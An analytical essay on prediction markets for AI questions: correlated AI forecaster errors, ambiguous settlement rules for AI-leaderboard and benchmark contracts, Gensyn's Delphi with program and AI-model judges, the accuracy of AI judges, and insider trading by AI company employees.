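Five traders add more than one only if their errors differ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. For an average of n equally good forecasters whose errors have correlation r, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

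n / (1 + (n − 1) · r).

Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, and adding more with the same correlation can't raise that above 1.3. Five people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.8 independent forecasters, and a hundred are equivalent to almost five.

The comparison probably exaggerates the problem. The paper measures each error against what happened, and luck in the outcome affects every forecaster's error in the same way. Two perfect forecasters who both said 30% would make identical errors, so better models will have more strongly correlated errors even if each reasons independently.

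Other evidence suggests models do share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at tests with right answers, where luck of this kind doesn't arise. On one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate pairs had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies built the models.

Similar models can distort a market more than a poll, because their combined money pushes the price further. Suppose an LMSR market opens at 50% with b at $1,000, and a model that assigns a probability of 80% trades with a risk tolerance of $200. Under the earlier formula for cautious traders, one copy of the model moves the price to 56%, ten copies to 72% and fifty to 78%. The price looks more confident as copies are added, but it still reflects only one model's opinion. An operator who lets people run AI accounts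 is unlikely to be able to tell from the trades whether fifty accounts are independent or copies of the same model.

Combining forecasts from different models helps. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested five current models and a specially trained one on yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The strongest general-purpose models made very similar forecasts, while those of Grok 4 and the specially trained model were more distinct. With five forecasts per question, the best mix drew on four different models, and using one model for every forecast was never best, however many forecasts were allowed. Quality still matters, as it did in the spring round. In Wilson's summer results, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals.

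An operator with five specialists could therefore add three or four good AI traders from different developers and give each a limited budget. The AI traders would keep the price in line with public news between the specialists' visits, but they could not supply information that only a laboratory's staff have.

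## Cases: AI questions with disputed settlement or insider traders

In April 2026 Kalshi listed a market called "What will be the top AI model this month?" One of its contracts would pay if claude-opus-4-6-thinking, a version of Anthropic's Claude, was the "top-ranked AI model" at 10 a.m. Eastern time on April 30. Gu and colleagues, who were running their trading program on Kalshi at the time, found that the published rule did not specify a leaderboard. Several organisations rank AI models, and their rankings can differ on the same day. The researchers dropped the market from the program's list and contacted Kalshi about such rules.

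Kalshi had in fact chosen a leaderboard. *TOPMODEL*, the binding terms for this series of contracts, dates from February 2026 or earlier and specifies Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena), where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Solflare's *Top AI model in April?*, a page where users of its cryptocurrency wallet could trade the same market, also listed LM Arena as the source, with claude-opus-4-6-thinking at 67%. The full criteria existed, but some traders had only the short version, including an AI program that forecast from whatever title and rule Kalshi's system sent it. An operator who wants AI traders to fill out a thin market should put the complete criteria in the text those programs receive.

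The binding terms in *TOPMODEL* don't mention style control, an LM Arena setting that adjusts scores for the length and formatting of answers and can change which model comes first. Solflare's page told traders to remove it. Kalshi also reserves the right to decide the payouts if it can't determine a result, and traders do not always accept such decisions. After the Super Bowl in February 2026, at least one trader complained to the US commodities regulator about how Kalshi had handled a market on whether the rapper Cardi B performed in the halftime show (Fortune, 2026).

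### Four ways to break a tie

LM Arena gives models the same rank when their scores are too close to separate statistically, so models can tie for first place. Venues have dealt with ties in at least four ways. In Kalshi's market on the best AI at the end of 2025, a tie would have settled every outcome as "no", according to Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*. Kalshi's later terms break ties by higher score, then more votes, then earlier release date. Polymarket has used alphabetical order, which in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* would have put Google ahead of xAI. In another Polymarket question, Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?*, a tie was enough for "yes", so two companies could both win.

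That last rule would be dangerous in a single LMSR market with one outcome per company, because the operator's loss limit doesn't hold if two companies win. The operator would need a separate yes/no market for each company. With nine companies and b set to $1,000, the loss limits of those markets would total $6,238, compared with $2,197 for one market with a single winner.

Precise wording does not attract traders by itself. Polymarket removed that ambiguity for April 17, 2026 by running separate markets with style control off and on. One of the contracts with style control on had 43 traders and about $12,000 in trades, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket activity. A similar contract a week later, on whether any unlisted model would lead, had 35 traders and $1,182 in trades, or about $34 per trader (Struct's *Will any other model be the top AI model on April 24* records 92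 trades). The broader question of which company would have the best model at the end of April drew $20.9 million across 27 contracts. But $3.2 million of that was on DeepSeek, which Accrue showed at 0.1%. Many of those traders were probably collecting a small, nearly certain gain on "no", which adds little to the forecast.

### A winner nobody listed

Kalshi also runs a market on which company's model will lead the coding average on LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly rewrite the questions so that models can't memorise the answers. The market settles at 10 a.m. Eastern time on December 31, 2026, and its terms clearly specify the settlement source. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from late August, compares the market's prices with an eight-member panel's forecasts.

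| Winner | Kalshi price | Panel's median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | almost 60% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | not reported | 36.7% |
| A company with no contract | no contract | 9.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led at the time with 85.99, about two points ahead of OpenAI's best model. Traders seem to have given that lead much more weight than the panel did. Seven of the eight panellists thought the most likely upset was a new OpenAI model under its Codex brand, which depends on OpenAI's release plans. The market is still open, so nobody knows yet which forecast was better, and one result won't be enough to tell.

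If a company outside the nine on Kalshi's list wins, every contract pays nothing. This was a real possibility in August, when Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was in fifth place with a model it had adapted from Moonshot's Kimi K3. In an order book, the nine prices can add up to less than $1 to allow for this risk. LMSR prices always add up to $1, so if the panel was right, the nine contracts together would cost about ten cents more than they were worth. Adding a tenth outcome for "any other company" fixes this, and with b at $1,000 it raises the operator's loss limit by only $105.

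### One result, two verdicts

A number from a named benchmark can still be ambiguous. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, and when it launched in March 2026 the best AI models scored under 1%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, in a run that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified. That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize's results as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Here are two settlement criteria that a careful person might have written in the spring:

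- "Yes" if ARC Prize verifies, by November 30, 2026, that an AI model has scored at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3.
- "Yes" if an AI model scores at least 90% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup by November 30, 2026.

The criterion that accepts any verified run settles as "yes", and the one that requires the standard setup settles as "no". The leading company also depends on this choice. Anthropic leads on the standard setup, where Mowshowitz puts its Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%, but OpenAI leads if adapted setups count. Both criteria are defensible, because an adapted setup is closer to how a customer would use the model, while a common setup allows a fairer comparison between models. A trader who had correctly foreseen a very strong model could still have lost their whole stake because of the judge's choice. To prevent this, the criteria should specify the setup, who runs the test, and any limit on what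 the run may cost.

The same problem arose with the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That July, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had earned 35 of the 42 points, enough for a gold medal, with three former medallists marking the proofs. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini, marked by the Olympiad's own coordinators. A question on whether any AI would reach gold that year settles as "yes" under either standard, but a question on which company would get there first settles for OpenAI if an announcement is enough and for Google if the marking has to be official.

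If a contract settles only when a prize is awarded, traders may wait years after the milestone for a settlement. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of its Millennium Prize Problems, but only after the solution has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. A contract on whether someone would prove it by the end of 2027 should pay "yes", but a contract on whether Clay would award the prize by then will pay "no" because of the two-year wait. Even with a later deadline, a trader who wants a 7% annual return would pay no more than 87 cents for a $1 prize contract certain to pay in two years.

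The word "solve" also needs defining, since people and AI systems may share the work on a proof. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave it 81%, and another quarter gave it 30%. Some of that disagreement may have been about how much of the work AI would have to do, but the size of that share can't be determined from the answers alone.

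### What counts as general AI

Metaculus has one of the most cited questions on artificial general intelligence, which it defines by four tests. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges talk with it and with people and try to expose it. It must be able to direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. It must average at least 90% on a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. A public demonstration can settle the question, and so can a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a vote by a small committee.

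Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, argue that definitions like this lead to earlier forecasts. A platform needs criteria that somebody can check, so its target is narrower than what most people mean by general AI, and easier to reach. They report a Metaculus median of about 2033 in early 2026, compared with 2047 for the broader definition in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

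The direction of the effect is plausible, but that gap is a poor measure of its size. The survey's median had moved 13 years closer since the year before, so another survey in 2026 might have produced a much earlier date. A checkable definition can also make the forecast date later. A system could do nearly all office work and still fail Metaculus's criteria because no robot could build the car. The definition also can't easily explain why the Metaculus median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033, since the target was already narrow in 2020. That fall mostly reflects a change in what forecasters expect from AI.

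An LMSR market could use such a list, but a separate market on each test would be better. The combined question settles only when the last test is passed, so its price doesn't show whether traders doubt the robotics test or the conversation test. Questions about old tests are also hard to settle, because few developers will bother to run a 2021 programming benchmark on a 2030 model, and the judge may have to rely on the developers' own statement.

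### Delphi: a program as judge

Gensyn designed Delphi to take discretion out of settlement. Its test version, which opened in December 2025, offered only markets on which of several AI models would win a machine learning competition. Gensyn planned to publish a commitment to the evaluation program and the test data before trading opened, so that nobody could change them afterwards. The program would score every model and pick exactly one winner, using a tie-break rule fixed in advance. Only one contract would therefore pay, which is the main condition for the LMSR loss limit.

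Anyone could rerun the program and get the same result. If two people disagreed, a referee would compare their records, find the first step where they differed and recompute only that step. Gensyn's *Introducing Delphi* presents this process as a way to avoid relying on a trusted intermediary. It was still a plan when the market opened, and Gensyn initially relied on publishing the evaluations. The method needs models that outsiders can run, which excludes models that companies offer only through their own servers. The question it settles is also narrow, since winning a fixed competition is not the same as reaching a milestone.

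Gensyn funded the operator's reserve, which it called the vault, during the test and planned to let outsiders deposit money later in return for a share of the fees and losses. It would set b in each market based on the most it was willing to lose there. In its example, ten models and a maximum loss of 40,000 tokens give a b of about 17,400. A 1% fee on every trade would cover the maximum loss once trades reached 4 million tokens, a hundred times as much. Few thin markets would reach that volume, and at 1% the Polymarket contract with $1,182 in trades would have raised $12.

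The fee also affects the forecast slightly. With a 1% fee, a buyer who believes "yes" is 60% likely stops buying at 59.4%, and someone who sells before settlement pays the fee again. Gensyn reserved the right to reduce b, even in existing markets, if the reserve ran low relative to the possible losses, which would hurt traders who want to sell early.

### Delphi: an AI model as judge

The version of Delphi that Gensyn launched in April 2026 takes questions on any subject and uses a dynamic pari-mutuel market instead of LMSR. A question's creator chooses an AI model as judge, lists the sources it should use and writes its instructions. According to Gensyn's *Create a Market*, a question can have up to 20 outcomes and the default trading fee is 2%. The creator receives 1.5% of the volume, and The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*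 (2026) reports that the other 0.5% goes to the platform.

Gensyn promised at the launch that "verifiable intelligent oracles, not insiders" would settle the markets. Ben Fielding, its chief executive, told The Block that the judge model is fixed in advance and that anyone can rerun its reasoning. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* makes a weaker claim, because creators can choose a model that runs on a company's servers, such as GPT-5.3 or Claude 4.6, and nobody can rerun those judgments and be sure of an identical result. Creators can instead choose a smaller model that anyone can download, such as Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, and publish a receipt that lets others repeat the computation.

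The downloadable model can't look anything up, though, so the creator has to find and enter the facts. In Gensyn's example, the question is whether the price of oil will exceed $120, and the creator enters the actual price of $107. If the creator had entered $127 instead, the model would have answered "yes", and everyone who reran the computation would have gotten the same answer, though the receipt would have made the wrong number visible. The option that Gensyn calls verifiable therefore depends more on the creator's honesty than the other option does, and creators have money at stake because the liquidity they provide leaves them with a position in their own market.

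Creators may sometimes prefer not to settle. If they miss the settlement deadline, which is 24 hours after trading closes, they forfeit the liquidity they put up and the traders get refunds. Suppose a creator has put up $500 and holds $5,000 of losing contracts through another account. Missing the deadline would save the creator $4,500.

### How often AI judges are right

Gensyn considers ordinary AI models good enough to settle most niche markets, though it admits that vague instructions led to wrong settlements during testing. Independent tests allow a rough check of that view. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports two, one by the data company Chainlink Labs and one by UMA, which runs the dispute system that Polymarket uses. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three models the same search results on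 settled Kalshi questions and let them vote. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) used only Polymarket questions whose outcome someone had formally disputed.

| Test | Judge | Questions | Agreed with the official verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainlink Labs | GPT-4o | 1,660 on Polymarket | 89.3% |
| UMA | UMA's own program | Polymarket | 75% |
| Kota | Vote of three models | 1,189 on Kalshi | 83.4% |
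| Wen and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.1 | 259 disputed on Polymarket | 89.6% |
| UMA, for comparison | People | Proposed answers | 98.2% |

The 75% is partly due to timing, since UMA's program answered many questions before their deadlines, and Kota cites a figure of about 90% for it. Even so, people did better than any of these judges. If a judge is wrong 17% of the time in both directions, an honest trader who thinks a milestone has a 1% chance should price it at about 18%, compared with about 3% at the human error rate.

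AI judges do best on questions with a published score. GPT-4o got 99.7% of the sports questions right. In Kota's test, the vote was right on 93% of sports questions but on only 58% of the 50 questions about companies and 6 of the 10 on science and technology. Always answering "no" would have been right on 59% of the whole set. AI milestones belong with the company and science and technology questions, though ten science and technology questions are far too few to estimate accuracy.

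Accuracy fell to 76% when each model could read the others' reasoning and revise its answer, mostly because models that had been right switched to confidently stated wrong answers. The models' errors were also correlated (0.53 to 0.69), so the vote beat the best single model by only one percentage point.

Kota's most useful result for a small operator is that the three AI judges were right 97.9% of the time when they all agreed and were confident, which happened on 47% of the questions. On the rest, they must have been right only about 71% of the time. An operator could let AI models settle the questions on which they confidently agree and pay a person to read the others.

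The result on disputed questions, which should be the hardest, measures only agreement with UMA's voters, who can be wrong. Their "no" on whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit, in a market that had attracted more than $200 million, is still controversial. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before each vote, but the web they searched already contained the outcomes. The researchers also don't report how often the voters chose "no", so a judge that always answered "no" might have scored well too.

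Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could tell from a question's rules that a dispute would follow. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time on a set where guessing gives 50%, and GPT-4o was right 40% of the time. They conclude that disputes come mostly from events and conflicting reports, and that clear wording matters little. The ARC-AGI-3 example suggests another reading, that a rule can look clear until a result arrives that its author hadn't imagined. An operator can't count on these models to catch such a rule in advance.

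All these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably do better. Nobody has published a comparable test of the small downloadable model on Gensyn's list, which is probably weaker than most of the models in the table.

### Traders who already know

People inside a company know release dates, benchmark results and the choice of a test setup before the public does. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI did not disclose the trades. Wired also described an analysis by the financial data firm Unusual Whales, which had flagged 77 Polymarket positions in 60 accounts since March 2023 as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of about $309,000 on the correct outcome.

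The dismissal is strong evidence that OpenAI staff have traded on inside information. The flagged accounts are weaker evidence, because a new account that makes a large bet looks like an insider's if it wins but attracts little attention if it loses. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the 60 accounts belonged to its staff or their friends.

OpenAI's policy forbids employees to use confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. Kalshi's rules, as Solflare displayed them for the April 2026 market, ban anyone who works for the source of the result, in this case LM Arena, and anyone with important non-public information about the result. An Anthropic employee could therefore trade on whether Claude would lead, unless they had such information, for example an unreleased model's scores. Kalshi's terms also set a level of $25,000 per contract and member, above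 which the exchange can ask traders to explain their positions. An insider's position in a market with $1,182 of total trading would be far below that level. Rules like these are easier to enforce on Kalshi, which checks its customers' identities, than on a venue where anyone can trade from a new cryptocurrency wallet.

In a thin market, an insider may be the only person who can make the price accurate. Suppose an LMSR market on whether a company will release a model by Friday stands at 20%, with the liquidity parameter b set at $1,000. An employee who knows it will can push the price to 95% for $2,773 and make a $1,558 profit. The operator pays for this and gets a nearly perfect forecast, which is the purpose of the subsidy.

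In an order book, the employee's profit comes from other traders. Someone who had left an offer to sell 1,000 contracts at 25 cents would lose $750 to the employee. Traders who expect such losses withdraw their offers or widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, which can leave a market that had few offers with none.

LMSR protects the other traders better, because an employee who trades later can't reduce what someone earns on contracts kept until settlement. But the employee can take a reward that somebody else was working for. Suppose a specialist studies public hints about the release and concludes that the price should be 60% instead of 20%. Correcting it would earn an expected $382, but if half the time an employee trades first, the expected profit falls to $191. Others may also mistake the employee's trade for manipulation, and a trader who pushes the price back from 95%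 to 50% loses $642 and might not return.

On long questions, insider trading improves the forecast too late to make up for the specialist trading it discourages. Employees may learn a release date only a few weeks ahead, so their trades improve only the end of a year-long forecast. Specialists who expect to lose the reward to insiders have less reason to trade in the earlier months, when a forecast would be most useful for planning.

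Insiders may also be able to change the answer. A company chooses when to release a model and which test setup to submit, and under Metaculus's definition of general AI, its own statement could settle the question. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with a stake in AI companies may also trade to influence public beliefs about AI timelines, which is cheapest where few others are trading. Banning insiders limits those risks, but it can leave a five-person market with no trader who knows more than newspapers have reported.
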